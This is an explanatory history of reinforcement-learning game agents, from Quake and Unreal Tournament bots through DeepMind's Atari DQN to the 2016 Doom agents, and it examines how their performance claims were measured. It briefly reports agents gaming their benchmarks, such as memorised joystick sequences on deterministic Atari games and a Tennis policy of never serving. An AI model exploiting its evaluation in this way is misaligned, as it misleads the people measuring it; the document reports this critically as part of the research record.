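Other researchers applied reinforcement learning to individual bots. In *Learning to be a Bot*, McPartland and Gallagher trained one controller to navigate and collect items and another to fight. They used Sarsa(λ), a relative of Q-learning that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next instead of the best one available. In *Creating Autonomous Adaptive Agents in a Real-Time First-Person Shooter Computer Game*, Wang and Tan (2014) also used rewards to train a different kind of neural network to play Unreal Tournament.

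### Aiming from the screen image

Matt Parker and Bobby Bryant of the University of Nevada, Reno, built the bot that came closest to the later Doom agents. In *Neuro-visual Control in the Quake II Game Engine* (2008), they modified the program that a human player uses so that their agent could read the pixels on the screen. Even the smallest display had 76,800 pixels, far too many for a network they could practically train. They kept a strip across the middle of the screen, divided it into two rows of 14 blocks, and gave the network the average brightness of each block.

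They also made the room visually simple, with a white floor, grey walls and a dark-blue enemy. The enemy wandered but never fired, and one hit killed it.

Artificial evolution set the network's 420 weights. Each of 128 networks had 24 seconds to kill the enemy as often as it could. Its fitness was the square of five times its number of kills, so three kills scored 225 and six scored 900. Networks with higher fitness were more likely to become parents. A new network took each weight at random from one of its two parents, with a 10 per cent chance of a small change, and replaced the oldest network in the population. The enemy stood still at first and moved slightly faster each time the average fitness passed a set threshold.

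The agents' behaviour depended on the layout of the blocks. When the blocks were narrow in the middle and wide at the edges, loosely like the human retina, all six runs produced agents that spun round until a dark spot appeared in the centre and then fired. With blocks of equal width, only one run in six did so. The other five produced agents that moved about shooting constantly, mostly ignoring what was on the screen. The 2012 study repeated the comparison with 24 populations for each layout, and the uneven blocks again did better.

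Parker and Bryant next added shadows and darker walls, which brought the room closer to the real game. Evolution alone now failed, and every population settled on spraying shots around. They then wrote a teacher program that read the enemy's coordinates, turned until he was straight ahead and fired. Before each trial, the network trained for 12 seconds on screen images while the teacher played, adjusting its weights to match the teacher's actions. Its offspring inherited these adjustments. The resulting agents did shoot at the enemy, though they occasionally shot at dark corners too.

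A third experiment put a large pillar in the middle of the room and replaced the hand-written teacher with an evolved network, which received 11 measurements of the walls and the enemy's position and speed. Agents trained by this network for 1,000 generations did better than agents that had evolved for 2,500 without a teacher. The generation counts were chosen to equalise computing time.

Once trained, these agents played from the screen alone, but in the harder rooms they had learned from a teacher that used information the screen does not supply directly. They never collected an item, left the room or faced an opponent who could hurt them.

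### The BotPrize

The bots that attracted the most attention were meant to seem human. *A Turing Test for Computer Game Bots* (Hingston, 2009) proposed a contest modelled on Alan Turing's test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. The BotPrize, first held in 2008, used Unreal Tournament 2004. Bots and people fought each other, and every player carried an extra gun for tagging opponents as human or bot. The main prize was for a bot tagged as human more than half the time.

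No bot won the BotPrize until 2012, when two did. *BotPrize 2012 Champion* (Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen) reports that MirrorBot scored 52.2 per cent and UT^2 scored 51.9 per cent. The next-best bot scored 36 per cent. *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary* (UT Austin News, 2012) reported that the human players averaged 40 per cent.

UT^2, built at the University of Texas at Austin, was part learned and part scripted. It used a fixed list of priorities to decide whether to fight, chase, collect a weapon or get unstuck. In combat, a neural network controlled its movements. The network had been evolved to deal damage, avoid damage and avoid hitting walls. When the bot got stuck, it replayed a path that a person had taken through the same spot. Its inputs were measured distances to walls and the directions of opponents.

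Jacob Schrum, one of the bot's builders, explained that a bot rewarded only for kills would evolve perfect aim, which would reveal that it wasn't human. The team therefore made the bot's shots less accurate at long range and during fast movement. They also had it pursue particular opponents when this made no tactical sense, as people do when they hold a grudge.

MirrorBot, by Mihai Polceanu, mostly followed hand-written rules for moving and shooting. When it met a player who was not attacking it, it recorded the player's aiming, jumping and crouching and played them back after a short delay. *The Believability Gene in Virtual Bots*, by Polceanu, Mora and colleagues, describes this as borrowing the humanness of real humans. It was a clever solution to the contest but involved very little learning.

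The test therefore rewarded bots for matching what judges expected of a person, and a stronger player could easily do worse. *In Artificial Intelligence Competition, Two Bots Pass for Human* (Taylor, 2012) reported that researchers attributed the result to the bots' programmed imperfections. Gizmodo objected that human players should have scored 100 per cent, so the judges had failed to recognise people.

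The samples were also small. UT^2 received 14 "human" tags from 27 judgments, and MirrorBot received 12 from 23. If each bot had received one fewer "human" tag, neither would have passed. The true rate for either bot could plausibly be anywhere from about 33 to 70 per cent. Risto Miikkulainen, who led the Texas team, said the result was "not a fluke", but the scores alone cannot establish that the bots seemed more human than the people did.

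In a later contest, in 2014, the organisers averaged the verdicts of players in the match with those of onlookers. MirrorBot entered unchanged and scored 0.467, below the threshold of 0.5. All four humans also fell below the threshold. The best of them scored 0.497, and MirrorBot finished ahead of the other three. The players in the match were much harsher judges than the onlookers, giving the humans an average of 16.6 per cent, compared with 68 per cent from the onlookers. Polceanu and colleagues sensibly concluded that a bot's score is meaningful only when compared with the scores of people under the same conditions. By that comparison MirrorBot did well in both contests, although it no longer reached 52 per cent once the scoring changed.

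### Why so little of this is remembered

The press was willing to write about shooter bots. MIT Technology Review covered the BotPrize, and in 2012 PC Gamer's *Unreal Tournament 2004 custom bots pass a deathmatch Turing test* joked that it might prove to be "the beginning of the end for the human race". But that story was about machines passing for people, in the centenary year of Turing's birth. The headline would have been the same whether a bot had learned its behaviour or copied it from the player in front of it.

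The learning systems gave reporters much less to write about. Geisler's results were error rates in a master's thesis, RETALIATE beat other programs, and Parker and Bryant's agent shot a harmless target in a bare room. None of them played a human opponent like Robertie or Nealey. The researchers' aims also differed from those of later laboratories. Laird and Geisler wanted livelier opponents for commercial games, and players who face a good bot cannot see how it became good. This evidence is circumstantial, but it fits what was and was not reported.

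Hardware limited the most relevant work. Parker and Bryant needed to run many copies of a game at once, and newer shooters required a graphics card for each copy. They chose Quake II because it was the most recent open-source engine that could render images without a graphics card. Even then, they could use only 28 numbers from each image.

Specialists overlooked the work as well. Parker and Bryant wrote in 2012 that no one else had used the raw screen image for AI in a first-person shooter. Kempka and colleagues missed this work in their 2016 survey of earlier research. The same year, *Playing FPS Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Lample and Chaplot, presented its Doom agent as "the first architecture to tackle 3D environments in first-person shooter games". Taken literally, that claim was wrong, although the Doom agents dealt with far richer images. *Autoencoder-augmented Neuroevolution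 for Visual Doom Playing* (2017) credited the Quake agents and noted that they worked from a screen averaged down to a much smaller array of values.

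## Atari games from pixels, 2013 to 2020

*Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013) presented a program that learned seven games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, from the screen image and the score. The team worked at DeepMind, a London company that Google bought in early 2014. Their sequel, *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning*, extended the tests to 49 games and made the cover of the journal Nature in February 2015.

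The program is a deep Q-network, or DQN. Like TD-Gammon, it uses a neural network to learn values from its own play. Theorists had since shown that Q-learning with a neural network can diverge, meaning that the estimates keep growing instead of settling. Most researchers had therefore gone back to weighted sums, which have better mathematical guarantees.

### The games and the methods before DQN

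In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) had introduced software for testing AI programs on Atari games. It gives a program the Atari screen, 160 by 210 pixels in up to 128 colours, and accepts the 18 possible inputs from the joystick and its button. They wanted to test general competence, so they needed many different games that AI researchers had not designed. To prevent tailoring to particular games, they proposed adjusting a method on a few games and then testing it on others. In their own experiments, they adjusted their methods on five games and tested them on 50 more, chosen semi-randomly.

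Their learners used Sarsa(λ), the relative of Q-learning that some shooter bots also used, and computed values as weighted sums of simple features, such as whether a certain colour appeared in a certain part of the screen. In 40 of the 55 games, learning beat trivial policies such as holding down one button. In Tennis the best policy was never to serve, which kept the player from losing points. The researchers were surprised that a learner that read the console's memory directly did no better than those that read the screen.

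Others had already combined neural networks with Q-learning, and even with camera images. Martin Riedmiller's neural fitted Q-iteration (2005) trained a network on Q-learning targets, but it retrained the network from scratch hundreds of times, which is impractical for a large one. In 2010 Sascha Lange and Riedmiller applied the method to simple real-world control tasks. One network first learned to compress the camera image into a few numbers, which Q-learning then used as input. Because the compression took no account of reward, it could easily lose a detail that covers few pixels but decides the game, such as a ball. Riedmiller later co-wrote both DeepMind papers.

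### How the deep Q-network learns

For each game, the program starts with a new network and random weights. It then repeats five steps:

1. It shrinks the screen to 84 by 84 pixels in shades of grey and stacks the last four images, because a single picture cannot show which way a ball is moving.
2. It passes the stack through a convolutional network. Such a network slides small filters across the image, so a filter that responds to a ball will respond to it anywhere on the screen. Three layers of filters feed a layer of 512 units, and the network's outputs are estimates of Q, one for each action that the game allows.
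3. It takes the action with the highest Q and holds it for four frames. Sometimes it picks an action at random instead. The probability of this falls from 100 to 10 per cent over the first million frames.
4. It stores the images, the action, the reward and the next images in a replay memory, which keeps the latest million steps.
5. It draws 32 stored steps at random and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss on them.

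The loss is the average squared error:

L(θ) = average of [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻) − Q(s, a; θ)]²

The bracket contains the same temporal-difference error that RETALIATE used to correct its table of 729 numbers. Here a network computes Q, and θ is its current weights. θ⁻ is an older copy, called the target network, which the program replaces with the current weights only at intervals.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. In an example with invented figures, the ball knocks out a brick for a reward of 1. The current network's estimate for the last action is 17.2, and the target network's estimate for the best next action is 17. With γ at 0.99, the target is 1 + 0.99 × 17 = 17.83. The error is 0.63 and the loss about 0.40, so training raises the current network's estimate slightly. If the player loses a life instead, this counts as the end of the game during training,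 and the target is the reward alone.

The replay memory and the target network address two causes of divergence. Consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order would get little variety. Its current policy would narrow the range further. If it mostly moved left, it would train mostly on scenes from the left of the screen. Random draws from the memory mix recent and older play, and the program can learn from each step many times. The second cause is a feedback loop. Raising the value of one situation usually raises the value of the similar situation that follows, which raises the target and pulls the first value up again. Computing the target with an older copy of the network, kept fixed for a while, interrupts this loop. When Mnih and colleagues disabled the memory, the target network or the convolutional layers, performance got worse.

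The designers still supplied some knowledge. They set every positive reward to +1 and every negative one to −1 so that the same settings would suit games with very different scoring. During training, they also told the program how many lives it had left, and they limited it to the actions that had an effect in each game. They chose the settings by trying them on five games, then kept them fixed for the rest. In 2013 they had made one exception, for Space Invaders. The program normally looked at every fourth frame, which made the game's blinking lasers invisible to it, so they had it look at every third frame instead.

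### What "human-level" meant

These were the average scores in 2013:

| Game | Random play | Best earlier reinforcement learner | DQN | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.2 | 6 | 168 | 31 |
| Enduro | 0 | 159 | 470 | 368 |
| Pong | −20.4 | −17 | 20 | −3 |
| Beam Rider | 354 | 1,743 | 4,092 | 7,456 |
| Space Invaders | 179 | 271 | 581 | 3,690 |
| Q*bert | 157 | 960 | 1,952 | 18,900 |
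| Seaquest | 110 | 723 | 1,705 | 28,010 |

DQN beat the expert in three games but fell far short in three others because, according to Mnih and colleagues, those games require long-term strategies.

The Nature paper summarised 49 games with a single scale, the human-normalised score:

100 × (agent − random) / (human − random)

Random play scores 0 on this scale and the human tester 100. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015), a DeepMind follow-up, gives the raw figures. In Breakout the random player averaged 1.7 points, the tester 31.8 and DQN 401.2, so DQN's normalised score was 100 × (401.2 − 1.7) / (31.8 − 1.7), or 1,327 per cent. It was 13 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man and zero in Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to cross a room full of traps to reach the first reward.

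Mnih and colleagues counted a score of 75 per cent or more as human-level, and DQN reached that in 29 of the 49 games. It beat the human tester in 23 games and outscored the best earlier reinforcement learners in 43.

The human was a professional games tester who practised each game for about two hours and then played around 20 rounds of up to five minutes. The tester could not pause or save, and played without sound so that the input matched DQN's. DQN had much more practice, training on about 38 days of play per game.

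The scale depends heavily on which human is used for comparison. DQN's highest figure, 2,539 per cent, came in Video Pinball, largely because the tester scored only 17,298, against 16,257 for the random player. In Seaquest, Bellemare and colleagues had recorded a beginner's average of 156 points. Measured against that beginner, their best weighted-sum learner of 2012 would have scored about 1,160 per cent, while DQN in 2015 scored 26 per cent against the professional tester. DeepMind's own human score for Space Invaders fell from 3,690 in 2013 to 1,652 in 2015, though the rules may have differed. DQN's 2015 result in that game was 121 per cent, but it would have been about 52 per cent against the earlier human score.

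The follow-up also gave the original DQN a harder test, in which it started from 100 positions that a human professional had reached instead of from the beginning of each game. The number of games at 75 per cent or more fell from 29 to 19, and in seven games DQN did worse than random play. The two results are not exactly comparable, because rounds could now last 30 minutes, which favours a player who survives longer. But in Tutankham the human's score fell only from 168 to 138, while DQN's fell from 187 to 32. Much of DQN's skill apparently applied only to situations that its own play led to. A version that trained with 100 copies playing in parallel reached 75 per cent in 25 games in the same test, so broader experience helped.

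### The dispute over credit

DeepMind's Kumaran and Hassabis (2015) called the work "the first demonstration of a general purpose learning agent" that could be trained end to end on a wide variety of tasks, in *From Pixels to Actions*, a post on Google's research blog. "End to end" means that one network learns to turn pixels into actions, with no separate stage for processing the image.

Jürgen Schmidhuber, of the Swiss AI lab IDSIA, publicly disputed claims in the abstract of the Nature paper and listed earlier work. His own group had a candidate for such work. In *On Learning to Think* (2015), he recalled that the group's large networks had learned from scratch in 2013 to drive simulated cars from video. Jan Koutník and colleagues had produced these networks by artificial evolution. Neither DeepMind paper cites this work.

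A few months after the Nature paper, Schmidhuber (2015) argued in *Critique of Paper by "Deep Learning Conspiracy" (Nature 521 p 436)*, which attacked a different article, that the inventor of a method should get credit for inventing it, and whoever makes it popular should get credit only for that. The rule is sensible, and under it DeepMind deserves less credit than it claimed, but credit for more than popularizing existing methods. Q-learning was decades old, and Long-Ji Lin had used a replay memory in 1993, though with a small network and a few numbers as input. Parker and Bryant's Quake agents had worked from a coarse version of the screen since 2008. The 2013 paper claimed the first deep network that learned control directly from images by reinforcement learning. That claim holds only if evolution does not count as reinforcement learning, and Schmidhuber counted it.

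Even the large set of Atari games had a precedent. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde pointed out in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) that Matthew Hausknecht and colleagues had already tested neural networks across the Atari games with common settings. Hausknecht's group used a method called HyperNEAT to evolve a separate network for each game. Their best players relied on a hand-made detector to locate objects, but DQN's average score still beat HyperNEAT's best single score in six of the seven games tested in 2013.

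DeepMind's system was the first to combine three features. Its network learned from the reward what to look for in the image, each update needed little enough computation for a large network to be practical, and training stayed stable across dozens of games with the same settings.

### Simpler methods on the same games

It was still unclear how much of the success came from deep learning. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) ran the kind of check that Pollack and Blair had recommended after TD-Gammon. They returned to the weighted sum and added, one at a time, three properties that DeepMind had built into the structure of its network.

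Liang and colleagues first added relative position. The old features recorded something yellow at a fixed place on the screen, while the new ones recorded that something yellow was three tiles below something red. With this change alone, the agent went from losing almost every point in Pong to winning 20–15 on average. They then added motion, by comparing the current screen with the one five frames earlier, and finally grouped neighbouring pixels of one colour into objects. The complete set had about 115 million possible features, though most never occurred. People had fixed all of them in advance, and the agent learned only the weights.

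Liang and colleagues trained their program 24 times on each game. Its median run reached 75 per cent of the human score in 20 of the 49 games and its best run did so in 34, compared with 29 for DQN. DeepMind had reported one run per game, using the best version of the network from that run. This method favoured DQN more than reporting a median run would have, but less than reporting the best of 24. Liang and colleagues concluded that their program was competitive with DQN, though probably slightly worse overall. On an ordinary processor, their program made between 56 and 300 decisions a second, compared with about five for DQN.

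In many Atari games, an agent did not need to learn its own features. This makes DQN's success somewhat less impressive, but Liang and colleagues designed their features after DQN had succeeded and used its structure as a guide. Their features also suited Atari's graphics, which are flat patches of a few colours. A network that learns its own features can be applied to a game that looks quite different without anyone designing new ones.

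Other researchers questioned the role of Q-learning. In 2017 groups at OpenAI and Uber trained deep networks on Atari games with evolution strategies and a genetic algorithm, which change the weights at random and keep or reinforce the changes that raise the score. Neither method estimates values, yet both rivalled the established learning methods in several games. Like the hill-climbing experiments in backgammon, these results make it hard to credit a learning rule just because an agent trained with it succeeded.

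### Stricter rules and better players

Neither the Atari console nor the research software had a source of randomness, so the same actions from the same start always led to the same result. A program could therefore score highly by memorising a long series of joystick movements without reacting to the screen, and some of the HyperNEAT players had exploited such sequences. DeepMind guarded against this by leaving the controls idle for a random number of frames, up to 30, before its agent took over.

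Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, found that hundreds of papers had used the games under differing rules but compared scores as if the rules were the same. They proposed a common standard. Its main element was "sticky actions", in which the console randomly repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one, disrupting memorised sequences. They also recommended that agents not be told when they lose a life, and that researchers report performance at fixed points during training and keep some games aside for testing. According to Toromanoff and colleagues' summary, sticky actions badly hurt the performance of a program that depended on memorised sequences but did not hurt DQN's. This is good evidence that DQN responded to what was on the screen.

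Toromanoff and colleagues retested Rainbow, an agent that combined six improvements to DQN, under stricter rules and measured it on a new scale in which 100 per cent was the human world record. On this scale, Rainbow's median score was 4.2 per cent in the originally reported results and 2.6 per cent in the retest. That drop is nearly as large as the gain from DQN to Rainbow, which took several years of research, when both agents trained under the same rules.

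In this research, "superhuman" had usually meant better than one professional tester after two hours of practice. On the older scale, Rainbow's median was about 200 per cent, twice the tester's level, while the median world record is about 4,400 per cent. A record is a severe standard because it is the best score anyone has registered, often after hours of play, whereas an agent's result is an average. Even without a time limit, though, Rainbow beat the record in only three of 58 games.

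In 2020, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human baseline in all 57 games of the usual set. *Learning to Play* attributes the success to a meta-controller, a component that adjusts how the agent learns in each game. *A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) objected that agents were still far from superhuman, because they learned slowly and had not beaten most of the human records. A person can play most of these games tolerably within minutes, but the score does not reflect how much practice a player has had.

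### Which claims held

Specialists thought DQN deserved its fame. Despite their criticism, Liang and colleagues wrote that it had "rightfully attracted a great deal of attention", and the textbook *Learning to Play* calls learning a policy from pixels a major achievement. The central claim, that one method with the same settings could learn many games from the screen, held up in every later test. Researchers soon applied the method to Doom.

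"A general purpose learning agent" was a looser description. DeepMind used the same learning method for every game but trained a separate network on each, so nothing learned in Breakout carried over to Pong. A reader of the blog post could easily have pictured a single program moving from game to game.

The best-known evidence of intelligence was a video of the agent playing Breakout. After 600 games it had learned to dig a tunnel through one side of the wall, so that the ball bounced around behind it and cleared bricks by itself. Kumaran and Hassabis called such strategies "surprisingly far-sighted". The network's estimates allow a simpler explanation. It valued the situation at about 17 while clearing the lowest bricks, about 21 when the ball was about to break through, and more than 23 once it had. Training had spread the reward for the later bricks back to the moves that preceded them,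 as temporal-difference learning should. The agent did learn to prepare for a distant reward, but it could do so without any idea of a wall or a tunnel, and its poor results from human starting positions suggest that its knowledge was narrow.

Kumaran and Hassabis also hoped the technology would lead to more useful products, and imagined asking Google's app to plan a backpacking trip through Europe. Some assistants can now do this, but they developed from language models trained on text.

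## How the Doom agents of 2016 learned to play

Researchers who moved from Atari games to Doom could reuse most of the deep Q-network, but their agents played deathmatches badly without extra help in training. Among the agents of 2016, Arnold learned from labels that showed whether an enemy was in view, F1 practised against opponents that gradually became faster and tougher, and IntelAct learned to predict its own health, ammunition and kills. Once trained, all three chose their actions from the picture and numbers that a human player sees on the screen.

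### ViZDoom and its first experiments

The three agents trained in ViZDoom, the research version of Doom from Poznan University of Technology. Its makers chose Doom partly because the game draws its pictures on a computer's main processor. Kempka and colleagues explained that a program can therefore read each picture without fetching it from a graphics card. Doom is also easier for a program to control directly than Quake III and Half-Life 2, which divide the game between a server and the players' machines. ViZDoom reaches its top speed of about 7,000 frames per second at 160 by 120 pixels. At 320 by 240 it runs at about 2,500, according to Wydmuch and colleagues.

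Researchers can build their own scenarios in ViZDoom by drawing a map, scripting what happens on it, and deciding what ends a round and what earns a reward. When the game waits for the agent to act, the same actions always produce the same result, so researchers can repeat a run exactly. A person can also play while the program monitors the game. Later versions can label every visible object and draw the map from above. The 2016 competition blocked such extra information during matches but allowed it in training, so an agent that played from pixels could have learned from much more.

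Kempka and colleagues tested the software on two tasks. In the move-and-shoot task, where the monster stayed still, the network received one colour image of 60 by 45 pixels and estimated Q for the eight combinations of left, right and fire. Each agent trained for 600,000 steps, which took about an hour and a half on a desktop computer. An agent that chose a new action at every frame averaged 51.5 points. One that skipped four frames between decisions, repeating its last action, averaged 82.2, and one that skipped forty averaged 56.2.

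Long skips made the agents clumsy because they could not make small movements. Short skips slowed learning, probably because the agents got through fewer rounds. In the same number of steps, the agent that skipped four frames completed about 105,000 rounds, while the one that skipped none completed about 7,000. Skipping frames helped mostly during training. The agent trained with four skipped frames still averaged 81.3 when it had to decide at every frame.

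The other task took place in a maze with an acid floor that steadily drained the agent's health. Medikits restored health and vials of poison reduced it. The agent earned a point for every frame it survived and lost 100 points for dying. During training it also gained 100 points for each medikit and lost 100 for each vial. After 29 hours of training it averaged about 1,300 points out of 2,100. It walked towards medikits and backed out of dead ends, but it often stopped and turned left and right, as if it could not choose a direction. From some starting positions it survived no longer than a random player.

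Kempka and colleagues called these agents' behaviour human-like, which seems generous. They did show that deep Q-learning could work from a first-person view, but neither task required an agent to hunt moving enemies.

### Why a deathmatch is harder than most Atari games

A Doom agent sees only what is in front of it, whereas most Atari screens show nearly everything an agent needs to choose a good action. Hafner (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning From Raw Pixels in Doom*, a bachelor's thesis at the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, listed what a single picture leaves out. Walls hide parts of the map, a flat picture does not directly give distances, and a still image does not show how fast anything is moving. The agent also cannot tell whether an enemy or item it saw in another room is still there. Stacking a few recent frames, the usual remedy in Atari games, reveals movement but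 covers only a fraction of a second, and an enemy behind the agent can stay out of sight for much longer.

Rewards also come late. To score a kill with a rocket launcher, an agent has to find an enemy, aim, and fire a slow projectile. If this takes ten seconds and the agent makes seven decisions a second, the reward follows about seventy decisions, many of them irrelevant. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the reward counts about half as much at the first decision as at the last. An untrained agent acts at random and almost never completes such a sequence, so its replay memory contains hardly any kills to learn from.

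Rewards are also rare in some Atari games, such as Montezuma's Revenge, but most Atari games give them often enough for an agent to find something useful by playing at random. In a Doom deathmatch, rewards are rare and the agent sees only part of its surroundings.

### What the standard methods achieved alone

By 2016 researchers had an alternative to the deep Q-network called A3C, short for "asynchronous advantage actor-critic". It is an actor-critic method, with a policy π and a value estimate V. Wu and Tian (2017), in *Training Agent for First-Person Shooter Game with Actor-Critic Curriculum Learning*, give the two updates in roughly this form:

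change in policy weights = α × (R − V(s)) × ∇log π(a|s) + β × ∇H

change in value weights = −α × ∇(R − V(s))²

R is the discounted reward following action a in situation s. The advantage, R − V(s), measures how much better the outcome was than the estimate. If V is 0.5 and R is 0.8, the advantage is 0.3 and the action becomes more probable. If R is 0.2, the action becomes less probable even though it earned a reward. H, the entropy, is high when the policy spreads its probability evenly over the actions. Rewarding high entropy keeps the agent from settling on one behavior too early. α and β control the size of the changes.

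"Asynchronous" refers to running many copies of the game at once. The copies are in different situations at any moment, so the program gets varied experience without needing a replay memory.

Hafner tried both methods on a deathmatch task that gave the agent little help. Enemies kept appearing in a large hall, and four side rooms held either health items or weapons and ammunition. The agent earned 1 point for each kill and nothing for anything else. The A3C agent also had a recurrent layer, which can serve as a memory by carrying information from one moment to the next.

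Both agents learned sensible behaviour but scored poorly. They turned towards enemies but overshot them, first to one side and then to the other. They did not keep track of enemies that left their view, and these often killed them from behind. This happened even with the recurrent layer, so the capacity to remember was evidently not enough. Some agents learned to walk backwards against a wall at an angle and slide along it until they reached a room with better weapons. Hafner never saw them use this trick to reach the health items, and suggested that this was because dying carried no penalty.

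Hafner trained his deep Q-network on only about two days' worth of play, and he thought that longer training or different settings might have improved the results. But the researchers who built the stronger agents had far more computing power and also found the standard methods inadequate.

### Arnold: learning to recognise an enemy

Guillaume Lample and Devendra Singh Chaplot of Carnegie Mellon University began with a recurrent version of the deep Q-network. In this version, a layer called an LSTM (long short-term memory) combines the current image o with its own previous output h, and the network estimates Q from the result:

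hₜ = LSTM(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), then Q(hₜ, a)

In a deathmatch this agent shot constantly, even when no enemy was in its line of fire. Lample and Chaplot tried penalizing it for using ammunition, but it kept shooting when the penalty was small and never shot when it was large. They concluded that the network could not reliably detect when an enemy was present.

Lample and Chaplot changed the game engine to report whether each training image contained an enemy, and trained the network to predict this label as well as estimate Q. Both tasks used the same convolutional filters, so any filter that helped to detect enemies was also available for choosing actions. Within a few hours the network detected enemies correctly about 90 per cent of the time. After 65 hours of training, the best agent with labels had more than 4 kills per death, while the best without them had fewer than 2, which is good evidence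 that the labels mattered. They also tried feeding a separate detector's predictions into the LSTM, but this gave no improvement, so the benefit apparently came from the shared filters.

Arnold also had a second network for navigation, an ordinary deep Q-network that trained on a map without enemies and could only move forward, turn left or turn right. During a match, Arnold used the navigation network when it detected no enemy or had run out of ammunition, and otherwise used the recurrent network. Having a separate network for navigation discouraged "camping", or waiting in one place for enemies to come past.

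The navigation network was most useful on unfamiliar maps, where Arnold had to find better weapons than its starting pistol. On three test maps, it raised the average number of kills in 15 minutes from 32 to 43, and kills per death from 3.12 to 6.94. On the small map where Arnold had trained, kills per death rose from 4.64 to 5.52, but kills fell from 167 to 138. The competition ranked agents by frags, not by kills per death.

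Both networks relied on reward shaping. The recurrent network gained reward for kills and picking up items, and lost it for suicide, injury and shooting. The navigation network gained reward for items and distance travelled, and lost it for walking on lava. *Arnold* (Chaplot and Lample, 2017) reports that training took about three days on two graphics cards for the known map and five days for the unknown ones.

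Arnold's most distinctive habit was crouching all the time, which its programmers made it do. Wydmuch and colleagues noted that none of the 2016 agents could aim up or down, so many shots missed a crouching opponent. Chaplot and Lample agreed that crouching probably explained Arnold's high number of kills per death. Crouching also slowed Arnold down, which made it harder for Arnold to follow and hit enemies, and they thought it got fewer frags as a result.

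### F1: a curriculum of harder opponents

Yuxin Wu of Carnegie Mellon and Yuandong Tian of Facebook trained F1 using A3C, without enemy labels. Its network received the last four frames, an enlarged copy of the centre of each frame to help with aiming, and the agent's health and ammunition. It chose among six actions: move forward, move left, move right, turn left, turn right and attack. Up to 255 copies of the game ran at once.

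When Wu and Tian trained an agent directly on the competition's known map, it learned nothing useful. They turned to curriculum learning, in which an agent starts with easy tasks and moves on to harder ones. F1 started on a simple square map with four pillars. Over eight levels of difficulty, its opponents went from a fifth of normal speed, 40 health points and pistols to full speed, 100 health points and rocket launchers. Each copy of the game drew its level at random, and the odds shifted towards harder levels when F1 scored more than 10 frags and towards easier ones when it did badly. F1 then moved to the competition map.

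The curriculum helped even on the simple map, where A3C learned more slowly without it and reached lower scores. In Wu and Tian's internal tournament, an agent trained only on the simple map averaged 3.56 frags on the competition map, compared with 8.58 for one trained on both. The built-in bots averaged 0.48, although they had access to the game's internal data.

Wu and Tian also set detailed rewards. F1 gained 1 point for a kill and lost 1 for dying. It lost 0.05 for each point of health lost and 0.04 for each unit of ammunition used, so losing 20 health points carried the same penalty as dying. It gained smaller amounts for picking up supplies and for travelling, and lost 0.03 whenever it barely moved. The program calculated the movement rewards from the agent's exact position, which the game supplied only during training.

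After training, Wu and Tian added rules that sped up F1's movements and freed it when it got stuck, for example behind an explosive barrel. These rules raised its average on the competition map from 8.66 to 10.34 frags in two-minute games, so training accounted for about five-sixths of the final score.

In another test, Wu and Tian examined whether F1 used movement in the picture. When they replaced the four recent frames with four copies of the current one, its average score fell from 10.34 to 8.50. When they reversed the order of the frames, it fell to 2.39. They concluded that F1 relied heavily on motion. The results suggest a weaker conclusion, since F1 kept over four-fifths of its score without any information about motion and did far worse only when that information was false.

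### IntelAct: predicting health, ammunition and kills

Alexey Dosovitskiy and Vladlen Koltun of Intel Labs dropped the single reward during learning. IntelAct learned to predict what would happen to three numbers after each possible action: its ammunition, its health and its kills. Dosovitskiy and Koltun (2016), in *Learning to Act by Predicting the Future*, called these numbers measurements and the method direct future prediction. The agent chooses its action a as follows:

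a = the action that maximises g · F(o, a, g)

Here o is the current image and measurements, and F is a neural network that predicts how much each measurement will have changed at several later times. The goal g is a list of weights for how much each change matters. The dot means the agent multiplies each predicted change by its weight and adds up the results.

IntelAct made a decision every four frames, or 114 milliseconds. It predicted how its ammunition, health and kills would change after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 decisions, but used only the last three predictions to choose an action, with weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 1. It also weighted the three measurements, and the standard weights were 0.5 for ammunition, 0.5 for health and 1 for kills. To make the units comparable, the program divided ammunition by 7.5 and health by 30.

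Suppose the agent can shoot at an enemy or walk to a medikit, and the network makes these invented predictions:

| Action | Decisions ahead | Ammunition | Health | Kills | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot | 8 | −1.5 | −3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Shoot | 16 | −3 | −6 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| Shoot | 32 | −3 | −12 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Walk to medikit | 8 | 0 | −3 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Walk to medikit | 16 | 0 | +15 | 0 | 0.25 |
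| Walk to medikit | 32 | 0 | +15 | 0.1 | 0.35 |

The first total for shooting is 0.5 × (−1.5/7.5) + 0.5 × (−3/30) + 0.2 = 0.05. Shooting scores 0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.40 = 0.525. Walking to the medikit scores 0.5 × (−0.05) + 0.5 × 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.45, so the agent shoots. If the goal were health alone and the predictions stayed the same, shooting would score −0.55 and the medikit 0.70, so the agent would walk to the medikit.

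Training is a form of supervised learning on examples that the agent produces by playing. The program records the agent's observations and actions, along with how the measurements later change, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference between the predicted and actual changes. This method learns from actual outcomes, whereas temporal-difference learning corrects one estimate using a later estimate. It avoids long delays by predicting no more than 3.66 seconds ahead.

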